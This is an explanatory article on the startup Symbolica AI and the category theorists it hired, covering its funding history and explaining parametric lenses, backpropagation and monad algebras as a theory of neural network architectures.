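# The category theorists at Symbolica AI

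## What was Symbolica, and which mathematicians did it hire?

George Morgan, a former engineer on Tesla's self-driving software, founded the startup Symbolica AI in 2022 to build AI systems that reason over structured data, such as computer programs and mathematical proofs. The company drew attention in 2024 for hiring category theorists to design neural networks. Category theory is a branch of abstract mathematics that studies objects, the maps between them and how those maps combine. Bruno Gavranović and Paul Lessard led the neural network research, which they called categorical deep learning. Symbolica now sells a framework for AI agents that runs on other firms' language models, and several of the mathematicians continue the research elsewhere.

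### Founding and funding

Morgan started at Tesla as an intern and left after four years over a disagreement about how to improve its self-driving system. *Vinod Khosla is betting on a former Tesla autopilot engineer who quit* (Goldman, 2024) gives Morgan's side of the story. Elon Musk and Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, were trying to improve the system with more data and computing power. Morgan thought the architecture, the way the parts of a network fit together, needed better design. He wanted models that could work through a problem by rules instead of only predicting the next word.

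The investor Vinod Khosla, an early backer of OpenAI, put in the first $2 million, probably to fund work on symbolic reasoning in general rather than category theory. Gavranović and Lessard gave this account in a comment under the mathematician John Baez's blog post *Machine Learning Jobs for Category Theorists* (2024), adding that the original plan was to learn by hypergraph rewriting. Their comment corrected Goldman's article, published two days earlier, which said Khosla paid Morgan to show that category theory could bring reasoning to AI models. Their account is more credible because they worked at the company and had little to gain from telling possible recruits that its first idea had failed.

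A hypergraph is a network of nodes in which one edge may join more than two nodes. For instance, a single edge joining the nodes 3, 0 and x can represent the sum 3 + 0 = x. A rewriting rule replaces one pattern with another. One such rule deletes any edge that adds 0 to a number and merges the result with that number. A computation is a long series of these replacements. Symbolica hoped this would make learning more efficient. Gavranović and Lessard say only that the approach "was eventually shown unviable", and that the company turned to categorical deep learning about five months before their comment, which would be late 2023.

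On 9 April 2024 the company announced its Series A, the first large round of venture funding after the seed. Tong's Reuters report, *Symbolica raises $31 million to develop AI systems to compete with OpenAI*, puts the round at $31 million, led by Khosla Ventures, with General Catalyst, Abstract Ventures and Buckley Ventures also investing. Other coverage gives $33 million, which VentureBeat's *Move over, deep learning* explains is the total of the Series A and the seed. Goldman gives $33 million for the Series A alone, which looks like a mistake. Symbolica then had 16 people, several of them mathematicians with doctorates. Its advisers included Stephen Wolfram, the creator of the Mathematica software, who has proposed a theory of physics based on hypergraph rewriting.

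Morgan told Reuters that Symbolica's first product would be a coding assistant, to launch in early 2025 at the earliest. He described a more ambitious plan in *Early OpenAI investor bets on alternative Sam Altman's approach to AI* (Albergotti, 2024). Customers would state the constraints a model had to satisfy, Symbolica would supply a suitable architecture, and the customers would use it to train their own models. These models would be smaller and narrower than GPT-4, but better at their one task. Morgan was "exceedingly confident" that the company could outperform the transformer, the architecture behind ChatGPT. Albergotti had not seen the technology and declined to vouch for it, and none of the launch coverage reports a test result.

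### Categories, functors and training

A category consists of objects and morphisms, which are maps from one object to another. If f is a morphism from A to B and g is a morphism from B to C, the category must also contain their composite, "first f, then g", which goes from A to C. Composing a chain of three morphisms gives the same result whichever adjacent pair is composed first. Every object also has an identity morphism, which leaves any morphism it is composed with unchanged.

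For example, the objects of a category can be data types such as words, numbers and parities (odd or even), with functions between them as the morphisms. One function takes a word to its length, and another takes a number to its parity. Their composite takes "tea" to 3 and then to "odd".

A functor maps one category to another, sending objects to objects and morphisms to morphisms while preserving composition and identities. "Lists of" is a functor on data types. It takes the type of words to the type of lists of words, and it takes a function on words to the function that acts on every entry of a list. For the list (tea, milk), computing all the lengths, (3, 4), and then all the parities, (odd, even), gives the same result as applying the composite function to each word directly. This holds for every list and every pair of functions. Since the type of lists of words is also a data type,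 this functor goes from a category to itself and is called an endofunctor.

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers inside it, its weights, and training is the search for good values. The standard method is gradient descent. One runs the network on examples whose right answers are available, measures the error with a single number, the loss, and works out how the loss would change if each weight moved a little. Then one moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

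new w = w − η × (slope of the loss at w)

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The smallest possible network multiplies its input by a single weight w. Suppose the input 2 should give 6. With w = 1, the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope of the squared error is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so with η = 0.05 the weight rises from 1 to 1.8. The output is then 3.6 and the squared error is 5.76. Further steps bring w close to 3.

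Real networks have millions or billions of weights in many layers. Each layer's output is the next layer's input, so a network is a composite of maps. To find the slopes, the training program works backwards through these maps from the last layer to the first, a procedure called backpropagation. Category theory is about composition, so category theorists have some reason to study neural networks.

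### The researchers who led the work

Gavranović, Lessard and John Wilmes led the research on which the company raised its Series A. Gavranović had just finished a doctorate on this combination of subjects at the University of Strathclyde in Glasgow, with the thesis *Fundamental Components of Deep Learning* (2024). Lessard and Wilmes had worked further from it, in very different areas.

Lessard joined in August 2023 as a senior scientist and later became a principal scientist. Before that, Lessard was a postdoctoral researcher in stable homotopy theory at the Centre of Australian Category Theory, at Macquarie University in Sydney. Homotopy theory studies shapes up to continuous stretching and bending. One of its basic operations is suspension, which raises a shape's dimension by one. For example, joining every point of a circle to a north and a south pole makes a sphere with the circle as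 its equator. Some features of shapes stop changing after enough suspensions, and stable homotopy theory studies those features. Its central objects are spectra, which are roughly endless sequences of spaces in which suspension links each space to the next.

In 1963 the mathematician Daniel Kan described spectra combinatorially, with triangles, tetrahedra and their relatives in other dimensions. Lessard (2022), in *Z-Categories I*, asks which algebraic structure Kan's description is a flexible version of. The answer takes a few steps:

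- An ordinary category has objects, in dimension 0, and morphisms, in dimension 1. An ω-category adds morphisms between morphisms in dimension 2, and so on upwards without end.
- From any ω-category one can make another by throwing away the objects and lowering the dimension of everything else by one.
- A **Z**-category is an endless sequence of ω-categories in which each comes from the next by this operation. Every step along the sequence adds a layer underneath, so the whole has cells in every dimension, negative ones included, and no bottom.

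Lessard's two-part series shows that spectra are, up to homotopy, the **Z**-categories with a chosen base point in which every cell has an inverse. Another of Lessard's papers, *On The Combinatorics of the Gray Cylinder* (2022), cites a doctoral thesis whose title states much the same result: "Spectra as Locally Finite Pointed Z-groupoids". Other mathematicians have taken up **Z**-categories. *Categorical spectra as pointed (∞,ℤ)-categories* (2024) defines the flexible version and proves it equivalent, in the pointed case, to a structure that had arisen separately. None of this work concerns machine learning, but Lessard's construction uses monads, endofunctors with extra structure that describe a kind of operation, and monads also appear in categorical deep learning.

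Wilmes was the one who had worked on the theory of training. According to Data Skeptic's podcast page *On the Complexity of Learning Neural Networks*, Wilmes earned a doctorate at the University of Chicago in 2016 under László Babai, then held a postdoctoral post at Georgia Tech. The papers listed in the MaRDI portal's *John Wilmes* are mostly on combinatorics and algorithms, such as a method for counting perfect matchings in graphs. By 2018 Wilmes was an assistant professor at Brandeis University. At Symbolica, Wilmes was a senior machine learning researcher who also led teams, according to The Org's *John Wilmes*.

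Wilmes's work at Brandeis concerned what can be proved about gradient descent. In *Gradient Descent for One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (2018), Wilmes and Santosh Vempala studied networks with a single layer between input and output. Brandeis University's *Guarantees for Training Neural Networks* (2018) summarises the result. If the data have n coordinates and a polynomial of degree k approximates the function to be learned, gradient descent comes close to the best possible error, and the number of units, examples and steps it needs grows roughly like n to a power proportional to k. The paper also proves that any algorithm that learns from the data only through statistical averages, including the many variants of gradient descent, needs a number of queries that grows in the same way. With 100 coordinates, n² is ten thousand and n⁴ is a hundred million. Complicated functions therefore take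 much more computation to learn, and no variant of the method avoids this. This result may have led Wilmes to take an interest in building structure into a network beforehand, though this is a guess.

### The recruitment of spring 2024

The day after the funding news, Baez counted six open posts for category theorists at Symbolica, in the United Kingdom and Australia. Symbolica asked for a doctorate and some subsequent work experience in its *Category Theory Scientist* advertisement, at least two years of that experience in *Senior Category Theory Scientist* (2024), and at least five in *Principal Category Theory Scientist*. For all three, it wanted expertise in category theory or type theory (the study of systems that assign a type to every expression in a program or proof) and a strong interest in machine learning. It also wanted people who would move between abstract constructions and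 the details of working code.

The machine learning posts reversed these priorities. Symbolica's *Principal Machine Learning Scientist* notice required deep knowledge of neural networks, papers at the leading conferences, experience with functional programming languages such as Haskell or Idris, and a strong interest in category theory or type theory. Besides doing research, a principal scientist would help design the company's internal procedures, plan its finances and staff its teams. A job board's copy of the *Principal Category Theory Scientist* (2024) notice for Melbourne gives the salary as US$220,000 a year.

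According to all the advertisements, Symbolica was building models to "manipulate structured data, learn algebraic structure in it", with a logic that people could interpret and verify. It would apply them to code synthesis (writing programs automatically) and theorem proving (constructing mathematical proofs automatically). These are sensible targets for such a group because programs and formal proofs have a strict grammar, and a computer can check whether they are well formed.

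Verity sent the call, *Category Theory / Type Theory / Machine Learning research posts at Symbolica* (2024), to a mailing list for type theorists on 26 May, with a closing date of 9 June. The British posts were at an office in Shoreditch, London. The Australian posts were remote with fixed hours and open to nearby time zones such as Japan's. The company was not hiring for any of these posts in the United States. Gavranović also mentioned two research internships in London in the forum thread *Symbolica* (2024).

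Symbolica's *Research Engineering Talent Pool* describes a second team, in the San Francisco Bay Area, that was working on the same two targets but was not actively hiring. Gavranović and Lessard wrote that this team had made independent progress on a text model that, unlike GPT-style models, did not produce its output one piece at a time. They said that this engineering work and the category theory together persuaded the investors, and that the plan was to merge the two.

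### Verity and Ghani

The two most senior mathematicians to join, Dominic Verity and Neil Ghani, came from the academic circles of the leads, Gavranović and Lessard. Baez (2025), in *Category Theorists in AI*, says that Morgan hired them at Gavranović and Lessard's suggestion. Baez did not work at Symbolica and reports this second-hand, but the mathematicians' careers are consistent with his account. Verity had been deputy director of the Macquarie centre since 2016, and Lessard was a postdoc there. Ghani had been Gavranović's doctoral adviser. Hiring this way is ordinary in a field as small as category theory, but it meant that the senior part of the research group had ties to Gavranović and Lessard that Morgan, who ran the company, did not share.

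Verity signed the May 2024 email as "Director of Symbolics". Verity's *Curriculum Vitae* lists the post as Interim Director of Research and dates it from May to August 2024. Verity had earlier programmed for Acorn Computers in the early 1980s, taken a doctorate at Cambridge, run equity derivatives trading for HSBC in Australia, and gone back to Macquarie in 2000.

Verity's most cited paper, written with André Joyal and Ross Street, introduced traced monoidal categories, which describe processes that feed part of their output back in as input. Computer scientists use them to model loops. Verity's later work is on ∞-categories, which have morphisms between morphisms in every dimension and whose laws of composition hold only up to those higher morphisms. Mathematicians have several rival definitions of ∞-categories. In *Elements of ∞-Category Theory* (2022), a book of more than 750 pages, Verity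 and Emily Riehl of Johns Hopkins University develop the theory without depending on any one definition.

Ghani is a professor of computer science at the University of Strathclyde. The university's *Professor Neil Ghani* page lists Ghani as principal investigator on Gavranović's doctoral project, which ran from 2019 to January 2024. The two also co-wrote a 2020 paper on compositional game theory, which builds large games out of smaller ones. Ghani is best known for containers, the subject of papers Ghani wrote with Michael Abbott and Thorsten Altenkirch between 2003 and 2005. *Distributive Laws of Monadic Containers* (2025) cites those papers.

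A container describes a data type by its possible shapes and, for each shape, the positions that hold data. For lists, the shapes are the lengths 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the shape 3 has three positions. For binary trees, the shapes are the branching patterns. To get a list of words, one chooses a shape and puts a word in each position, and this construction gives the functor "lists of". Containers separate the form of data from its contents in this way for lists, trees and the syntax of programs. A 2015 paper, which *Monoid Structures on Indexed Containers* (2025) cites, extended the idea to indexed containers, which cover families of types such as "lists of length n" for each n.

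## What had Bruno Gavranović worked out before he joined?

Between 2019 and early 2024, Gavranović and several co-authors worked out how to build the usual training procedure for neural networks from one kind of mathematical object, the parametric lens. Their account covers many known methods, and they wrote software that trains small networks this way. They did not show that the approach leads to better networks.

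### A category of horses and zebras

Gavranović came to category theory from programming. As a computer science student at the University of Zagreb, he reimplemented about a dozen published neural network systems and wrote his own backpropagation software, according to his CV (Gavranović, 2022). One of those systems was CycleGAN, which translates between two kinds of picture, such as photographs of horses and zebras. It became the subject of his master's thesis, *Compositional Deep Learning* (2019), and of a conference paper based on the thesis.

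No photographs show the same animal as both a horse and a zebra, so there are no correct outputs to train on. CycleGAN instead trains two networks, f from horses to zebras and g from zebras to horses, with two requirements. First, the pictures they generate must pass as real to other networks, called discriminators, which learn to tell generated pictures from real ones. Second, converting a picture and then converting it back must give roughly the original, so g(f(a)) ≈ a for every horse picture a, and f(g(b)) ≈ b for every zebra picture b. Without the second requirement, f could produce the same convincing zebra for every horse.

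Gavranović (2020), in *Learning Functors using Gradient Descent*, described this system as a small category. It has two objects, Horse and Zebra, the morphisms f and g with all their composites, and two equations that set each round trip equal to the identity. He called such a category a schema, a term from database theory, where similar equations specify which records must agree. Choosing an architecture and its weights assigns a set of images to each object and a function to each morphism. With random starting weights, the round trips do not return the original images, so this assignment breaks the equations and is not a functor on the schema. Training therefore includes a penalty for the average difference between the two sides of each equation. If the penalty falls to zero, the equations hold, at least on the training images, and the network has learned a functor.

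The same recipe applies to any collection of networks and any equations between paths through them. Gavranović tried it on a new task, using the objects and equations of CycleGAN with different data. One object was pictures of people wearing glasses, and the other was pairs consisting of a bare face and a description of some glasses. He trained one network to remove the glasses and another to add them. The data came from CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities, which he split by whether each was labelled "eyeglasses". He had no pictures of glasses alone, so he used a list of 100 random numbers as the description.

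The trained networks could add, change and remove glasses, and the same 100 numbers gave a similar style of glasses on different faces. But training was unstable, the glasses varied little, and a faint outline sometimes remained after removal. Apart from the training losses, Gavranović judged the results only by eye, and he did not compare them with another method. It's hard to tell from this experiment whether the category theory helped, because someone who knew CycleGAN could have swapped the dataset without the theory.

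### Parametric maps and lenses

For his doctorate under Ghani, Gavranović moved from studying one system to studying training in general. Fong, Spivak and Tuyéras (2017) had already given a categorical model of backpropagation in *Backprop as Functor*, and Gavranović had programmed it in Haskell. Their basic object was a "learner", a function together with its rules for updating its weights and for passing information back. Cruttwell, Gavranović, Ghani, Paul Wilson and Fabio Zanasi (2021) separated this learner into its parts in *Categorical Foundations of Gradient-Based Learning*, which appeared at the European Symposium on Programming in 2022.

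A parametric map is a function

f: P × A → B

which takes a parameter from P as well as an input from A and returns an output in B. Fixing the parameter gives an ordinary function from A to B, and training is a search through these functions. For a neural network, P holds all possible settings of the weights. To compose f with a second parametric map, Q × B → C, one feeds the output of the first into the second and keeps both parameters, which gives a map Q × P × A → C. A ten-layer network is therefore a single parametric map whose parameter is the list of all ten layers' weights. Parametric maps form a category called Para.

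Para covers only the forward direction, from input to prediction. Training also needs corrections to travel back, and for this the authors used lenses. A lens has two parts:

- a forward part f: A → B, which turns an input into an output
- a backward part f\*: A × B′ → A′, which takes the original input and a requested change to the output, and returns a requested change to the input

Here A′ and B′ are the changes that belong to A and B. Lenses with forward parts f from A to B and g from B to C compose into a lens whose forward part runs f and then g. Its backward part takes a requested change c′ at C, uses g\* to turn it into a change at B, and then uses f\* to turn that into a change at A. Lenses had earlier uses in databases and in game theory, where the backward part carries payoffs instead of corrections.

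A reverse derivative turns an ordinary function into a lens by supplying the backward part, written R[f]. For a function of one number, R[f](x, v) is the slope of f at x multiplied by v. For functions of many numbers, the single slope becomes a table of slopes, one for each pair of an input and an output. The chain rule of calculus then reads

R[f then g](a, c′) = R[f](a, R[g](f(a), c′))

and the right-hand side is exactly the backward part of the composite lens. For example, let f square a number and let g triple it. At the input 5 with a change of 1 at the far end, g passes back 3, and f multiplies this by its slope of 10 to give 30. The composite function is 3x², whose slope at 5 is also 30. So it makes no difference whether one composes the functions first and then differentiates, or turns each function into a lens and composes the lenses. In the language of categories, the step from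 f to the pair (f, R[f]) is a functor.

Backpropagation works layer by layer for this reason. Programmers knew the rule long before, but the categorical version makes clear how few assumptions it needs. In 2019, Robin Cockett and colleagues had listed seven axioms for an abstract reverse derivative. Cruttwell and colleagues needed only five of them, and the other two concern higher derivatives. In the blog post *Towards Categorical Foundations of Learning* (2021), Gavranović said the paper was about finding the minimal structure that learning requires.

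A parametric lens combines the two ideas. Its forward part takes a parameter and an input and returns an output. Its backward part takes the parameter, the input and a requested change to the output, and returns changes for the parameter and the input.

### One training step

A model alone cannot learn, because nothing tells it what change to make. Three further pieces supply this, and each of them is also a lens:

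- The loss compares the prediction with the right answer. It is a parametric map whose parameter is the right answer.
- The learning rate sits at the far end. It takes in the loss and returns a fixed negative number, which starts the backward pass.
- The optimiser sits on the parameter side of the model. Going forward, it hands over the current parameter. Going backward, it adds the requested change to the parameter.

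Ordinary gradient descent works for the model y = p·x as it did for the one-weight network earlier. Suppose p = 2, the input x is 3, the right answer t is 10 and the loss is ½(y − t)². The output is then 6 and the loss is 8. The signal that goes back is 6 − 10 = −4, so the gradient for p is −4 × 3 = −12. With a learning rate of 0.1, p becomes 3.2 and the next output is 9.6.

The lenses give the same result, but they apply the factor −0.1 at the start of the backward pass instead of at the end. The forward column below runs from top to bottom, and the backward column then runs from bottom to top.

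| Piece | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | hands over p = 2 | 2 + 1.2 = 3.2, the new p |
| Model | 2 × 3 = 6 | 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, the change for p |
| Loss | ½(6 − 10)² = 8 | −0.1 × (6 − 10) = 0.4, the change for the output |
| Learning rate | takes in 8 | returns −0.1 |

The model also returns a change for its input, 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, which ordinary training discards. Keeping this change and discarding the one for p moves x from 3 to 3.8 and raises the output from 6 to 7.6. Deep dreaming uses this idea to alter a picture while leaving the trained network unchanged. Given a landscape and the label "cat", it changes the landscape step by step so that the network classifies it as more cat-like. In terms of lenses, the only difference from training is that the optimiser is attached to the input instead of the parameter.

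Separating the pieces also removed the requirement that the derivative of the loss be invertible, a condition that people who train networks do not impose. Fong and colleagues needed it because their learners passed back a preferred input instead of a change to the input. The first version of the 2021 paper still used an inverse here, but a later version removed it. Cruttwell and colleagues also corrected a small mistake in one of the earlier paper's theorems.

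### Other optimisers and Boolean circuits

Most networks train with something more elaborate than plain gradient descent. An optimiser with momentum, for example, stores its previous change and mixes it into the next one. To include such optimisers, Gavranović and his co-authors gave the optimiser lens memory alongside the parameter. This also covers Adagrad and Adam, popular methods that adjust the step size for each weight separately.

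The most persuasive case is probably Nesterov momentum, which computes the gradient at the point where the parameter is heading rather than where it is now. Programmers usually add a special function for this look-ahead. The lens framework already had a place for it in the forward part of the optimiser, which in plain gradient descent only passes on the parameter p.

Gavranović went further in *Towards Categorical Foundations of Learning*, where he called optimisers "hardwired meta-learners" and suggested that one might train them too, since they are the same kind of object as networks. Other researchers had already trained optimisers in a 2016 paper that he cited.

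The framework also applies to Boolean circuits, which compute with bits rather than ordinary numbers. A circuit can be written as a polynomial in which 1 + 1 = 0. Such polynomials have a reverse derivative that satisfies the same axioms, so the same lenses can train a circuit. If the model is again p·x, now with p = 0, x = 1 and a correct answer of 1, the output is 0 and the error is 0 + 1 = 1. The learning rate passes the error back unchanged, the model multiplies it by x to get 1, and the optimiser adds this to p. The new p is 1, which gives the correct output.

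*Categorical Foundations of Gradient-Based Learning*, Zanasi's 2022 abstract for a talk on the paper, called Boolean circuits "previously unexplored" for these techniques. Most machine learning research had not explored them, but Wilson and Zanasi had published almost exactly this method in 2020, also starting from reverse derivatives. So category theory led to a new training method, though the method came before the general framework.

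### The tests

Gavranović and his coauthors wrote a Python library in which a programmer builds a network by composing lenses. A standard layer is three lenses in a row: one multiplies the input by the weights, one adds a constant to each result, and one applies a fixed nonlinear function. Composing the backward parts of the lenses gives the gradients.

The code, published as *Numeric Optics*, contains experiments on two standard datasets. Iris has four measurements for each of 150 flowers from three species. The Iris experiments train two networks, one with a single layer and one with 20 hidden units, for 400 passes through the data each. MNIST consists of images of handwritten digits. The MNIST experiment trains a small convolutional network, which slides the same small filters over the whole image, for four passes through the training images. This network has 1,527 weights, very few even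 for 2021.

Each experiment has a counterpart written in Keras, a widely used deep learning framework, with the same layers and learning rate. Cruttwell and colleagues report comparable accuracy on MNIST but give no figures. The Iris script measures accuracy only on the flowers used for training, so it doesn't test how well the model classifies new ones.

The two programs should reach comparable accuracy because they compute the same gradients and take the same steps, so a large difference would have meant a bug. The tests support the claim that the library is correct, which was their purpose, but they do not show whether lenses make training faster or more accurate. Speed was clearly not a priority, since the convolution code uses nested loops that are marked for replacement in the comments.

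### From the paper to the thesis

Gavranović had noted in the CycleGAN paper that the contest between generator and discriminator still lacked a categorical description. *Deep Learning with Parametric Lenses* (Cruttwell, Gavranović and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the 2021 paper, gives one for a variant called the Wasserstein GAN. In this description the discriminator appears twice, once for a generated picture and once for a real one, with the same weights in both places. In the backward pass, each copy returns a change for those weights, and the changes are added together. Generated pictures carry the label 1 and real ones the label −1, so they push the discriminator in opposite directions, which works because the loss of a Wasserstein GAN is a subtraction.

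His doctoral thesis, *Fundamental Components of Deep Learning*, generalises both parts of the construction. Parameters no longer have to be the same kind of thing as the data. Lenses become a special case of weighted optics, in which the forward part saves some information, not necessarily the whole input, for the backward part. The second half of the thesis applies the theory to backpropagation, supervised learning and architectures including recurrent networks, graph networks and transformers.

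### Does the framework improve anything?

So far, all of this redescribes methods people already used. The update from 2 to 3.2 is the same with or without lenses. This leaves open whether researchers can use the framework to predict which network will learn a task well, or to improve a network.

Cruttwell and colleagues defend their approach mostly on grounds of clarity and reuse. They argue that lenses simplify the computation of gradients and let a programmer swap in a new optimiser by defining one new lens. This is a fair description of their library, but Keras also computes gradients automatically and lets users change the optimiser, so the practical gain over existing tools is unclear. The researchers also hoped that richer types would later allow machine learning programs that are correct by construction, but they left this to future work.

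Gavranović goes further in the thesis and calls his framework "not merely descriptive, but prescriptive". He means that a programmer can translate its definitions directly into code, given a language with enough features. That is useful to someone writing a deep learning library, but it's a weaker claim than "prescriptive" suggests, because the framework doesn't specify which network to build.

CyberCat Institute's *Autodiff through function types* (2026), a later joint work with Gavranović, explains why lenses alone cannot answer that question. It extends backpropagation to programs that take functions as inputs. This seems to remove the need to design architectures, because the parameter could be any function from A to B and the model could simply apply it to the input. Every learning problem would then have the same architecture.

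The backward pass does work in this setting. The gradient for a function is a finite list of pairs, each containing an input at which the program called the function and a correction to the output there. The optimiser then changes the function only at those inputs. If the training data pair the input 3 with the output 10, gradient descent corrects the function at 3 and leaves its value at 4 unchanged, so the model memorises its examples and learns nothing about other inputs. To do better, one has to restrict the search to a family of functions in which a correction at 3 also affects 4, such as a neural network with adjustable weights. But choosing that family means choosing an architecture, so the shortcut leads back to ordinary deep learning "with extra steps".

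In 2024, Gavranović had already identified architectures as the gap in deep learning. In *Fundamental Components of Deep Learning*, he compared the field to alchemy, in which people found recipes that worked without knowing about atoms, and wrote that neural network architectures have no equivalent of the periodic table.

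## How did the researchers' mathematics become the company's plan?

Symbolica turned to categorical deep learning around November 2023, after its work on hypergraph rewriting had failed. Gavranović, Lessard and four researchers at Google DeepMind then wrote a paper that applied category theory to neural network architecture, which Gavranović had identified in his thesis as a gap. They showed that several known architectures follow from one algebraic definition, but they did not build or test a new architecture.

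### The turn of late 2023

The date comes from Gavranović and Lessard's comment of 11 April 2024. Baez has given two other accounts. On 10 April 2024, he wrote that Khosla's seed money was for category theory. In February 2025, he wrote that Morgan began with hypergraphs and that the researchers' position paper then led the company to change direction.

The 2025 version is closer to the leads' account, but it probably has the order wrong. Gavranović and Lessard say the company changed direction just after Gavranović finished his thesis, and that writing the position paper was one of the first jobs after that. The preprint came out in early 2024, shortly before the Series A. It may well have helped to raise the money, but it came too late to cause the change. Lessard had also joined the company while hypergraphs were still the plan.

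The investors backed both the categorical theory and the engineers' text model, which was not autoregressive (it did not write one piece at a time). Gavranović and Lessard reported "significant, independent, and concrete progress" on the model but did not describe its design or give any results. CyberCat Institute's *Learning with Invariant Preferences*, written by researchers close to Gavranović, gave the theory most of the credit for the funding round, whereas the two leads credited both the theory and the model.

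The leads planned to merge the two by using categorical algebra to formalise how a model finds structure in data. This would have needed new theory, because the sequence-generating networks in the position paper produce one item at a time.

### Equivariant layers as homomorphisms

The theory appeared in *Position: Categorical Deep Learning is an Algebraic Theory of All Architectures* (Gavranović, Lessard and colleagues, 2024), at the International Conference on Machine Learning. It starts from two ways of describing a network, by the constraints it must satisfy or by the operations it performs. Researchers in geometric deep learning start with constraints. They choose the symmetries of their data and work out which layers respect them. Programmers who use software such as PyTorch write out the operations. They can run almost any network, but it's hard to tell from the code which constraints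 a network satisfies. Gavranović, Lessard and their colleagues wanted one theory that covers both descriptions.

Suppose three cells form a circle, so the right neighbour of the last cell is the first. A layer adds to each cell the value of its right neighbour, which turns [1, 2, 4] into [3, 6, 5]. Shifting this result one place to the right gives [5, 3, 6]. Shifting the input first gives [4, 1, 2], which the layer also turns into [5, 3, 6]. The two orders agree for every array, so the layer is equivariant. A layer that doubles only the first cell is not equivariant, because applying it before the shift gives [4, 2, 2] and applying it afterwards gives [8, 1, 2].

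The shifts form a group, a collection of transformations that one can combine and undo. Three definitions turn equivariance into algebra:

- A monad is an endofunctor M with two extra maps, one from X to M(X) and one from M(M(X)) to M(X), which obey certain laws. For shifts, M(X) consists of pairs (g, x), where g is a shift that has yet to act on the array x. The first map pairs x with the shift by zero. The second turns (g, (h, x)) into (gh, x), which combines two waiting shifts into one.
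- An algebra for the monad is a set A with a map from M(A) to A that carries the operation out. Here it sends the pair (shift by one, [1, 2, 4]) to [4, 1, 2]. Shifting by zero must change nothing, and two shifts in a row must have the same effect as the combined shift.
- A homomorphism is a map f from one algebra to another that gives the same result whether one applies it before or after the operation.

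If g ▸ x stands for the array x shifted by g, the condition on f is

f(g ▸ x) = g ▸ f(x)

and this is the definition of equivariance. The equivariant layers are therefore the homomorphisms for the group action monad.

For a linear layer, the equation also determines which weights must be equal. A linear layer on three cells has nine weights, one for each input-output pair. If the first output is ax₁ + bx₂ + cx₃, equivariance forces the second to be ax₂ + bx₃ + cx₁ and the third to be ax₃ + bx₁ + cx₂. Only three distinct weights remain, and the layer above has a = b = 1 and c = 0. With a thousand cells, equivariance would reduce a million weights to a thousand. A layer that shares weights this way is convolutional, the standard kind for images. Gavranović and colleagues work out the case of two pixels and treat graphs and spheres in the same way.

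Up to this point the researchers have only restated geometric deep learning. In his talk *Categorical Deep Learning* (2024), a week after the funding news, Gavranović called this "in many ways, a trivial step" and said its value was that it generalises.

### Lists, trees and automata

Every operation in a group can be undone, but programs often destroy information. For example, two different road maps can have the same shortest distances between all their towns, so nobody can recover the map from the distances. In his talk, Gavranović listed recursion, dynamic programming and external memory among the things geometric deep learning cannot handle.

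The algebra needs little change to include operations g that have no inverse, because the pairs (g, x) still form a monad. One can also drop the monad structure and keep only an endofunctor F. An algebra for F is a set X with a map from F(X) to X, and the map doesn't have to satisfy any laws.

For lists of numbers, an element of F(X) is either a marker for "nothing" or a pair made of a number and an element of X. The lists themselves form an algebra, which sends "nothing" to the empty list and the pair (1, [2, 3]) to [1, 2, 3]. The numbers form another if we send "nothing" to 0 and the pair (a, h) to a + 0.5h. A homomorphism f from lists to numbers must then satisfy two equations:

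f(empty list) = 0

f(a followed by the rest) = a + 0.5 × f(the rest)

Only one function satisfies both. Programmers call it a fold, and it works through the list from right to left. For [1, 2, 3], it starts with h = 0, then computes 3 + 0 = 3, 2 + 1.5 = 3.5, and 1 + 1.75 = 2.75.

The second equation resembles equivariance. Putting a 4 at the front of the list changes the result in a predictable way, from 2.75 to 4 + 0.5 × 2.75 = 5.375. But adding an element is not a symmetry, since it produces a longer list.

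Trees work similarly. Their endofunctor has two cases, a leaf or a pair of subtrees, and the fold combines the results from the two subtrees. For automata, the map runs the other way, from X to F(X), and mathematicians call this a coalgebra. A Mealy machine, for example, takes an input in its current state and returns an output and a new state. It can do this forever, as a server does, whereas a fold stops at the end of its list.

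### Recurrent networks and shared weights

The factor 0.5 was fixed in that example. In a neural network it would be a weight w that training adjusts, and the update would be the parametric map that sends w, a and h to a + wh. A recurrent network applies such an update, called its cell, to each item of a sequence, with h as its memory. In Para, the category of parametric maps, the cell is an algebra for the list endofunctor. Algebras for the tree endofunctor give recursive networks, which people have used to process the grammatical structure of sentences. Coalgebras for the Mealy machine's endofunctor are recurrent networks that also return an output at every step.

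Composition in Para keeps every parameter, so three steps of the cell on [1, 2, 3] have three separate weights:

1 + w₁(2 + w₂(3 + w₃ × 0))

A recurrent network uses the same weight at every step. Para can express this because it also contains maps between parametric maps, called reparameterisations. The reparameterisation that sends w to (w, w, w) copies one weight into all three places. With w = 0.5, the result is again 2.75.

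Copying also determines how to train the shared weight. With a single w, the formula becomes 1 + 2w + 3w², whose slope at 0.5 is 5. The slopes for the three separate weights are 3.5, 1.5 and 0, which also add up to 5. This is why the backward pass added the two changes for the discriminator's shared weights in the Wasserstein GAN.

Programmers have tied weights for decades without this theory. Gavranović and colleagues add a theorem about where the copying comes from. They consider algebras in Para that obey the monad's laws up to a reparameterisation instead of exactly. One law compares two operations in a row, which use two sets of parameters, with a single combined operation, which uses one. The comparison needs a map from P to P × P. The law about doing nothing needs a map that discards P. They prove that these two maps must obey the rules for copying and deleting, and for ordinary sets,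 only actual copying and deleting obey them.

### What the paper shows

The paper offers derivations, some proofs and an important conjecture, but no experiments. A recurrent cell is an algebra for an endofunctor, but the general theory describes the whole network with a monad generated from that endofunctor. For maps without parameters, the two descriptions are known to be equivalent under suitable conditions. Gavranović and colleagues conjecture that the equivalence also holds for maps with parameters. They check the copying for a recurrent network directly, so that example does not depend on the conjecture.

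The authors therefore hope, but have not shown, that their theory covers "all architectures," as the title claims. Their worked examples are older designs, and they credit a 2015 blog post by Christopher Olah with first suggesting the link to lists and trees. The theory also leaves most of the design to the user. According to the theory, a network for lists should be a fold, but nothing in it favors the update a + wh over any other.

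A position paper argues for a direction of research, so it may be too much to expect experiments in one. In a forum thread, *Discussion* (Kimmey, 2024), Baez called the paper "a sketch of a plan" and expected commercial results to take at least a year or two.

### Can transformers learn recursion?

To sell new architectures, Symbolica also needs the existing ones to fall short. Gavranović acknowledged in his talk that the transformer challenges the idea of building structure in, since it learns a lot of structure from data. In another comment on 11 April 2024, he answered that transformers learn symmetries well enough but fail at structured recursion, such as folds over lists and trees. He framed this as a question of how many examples a network needs.

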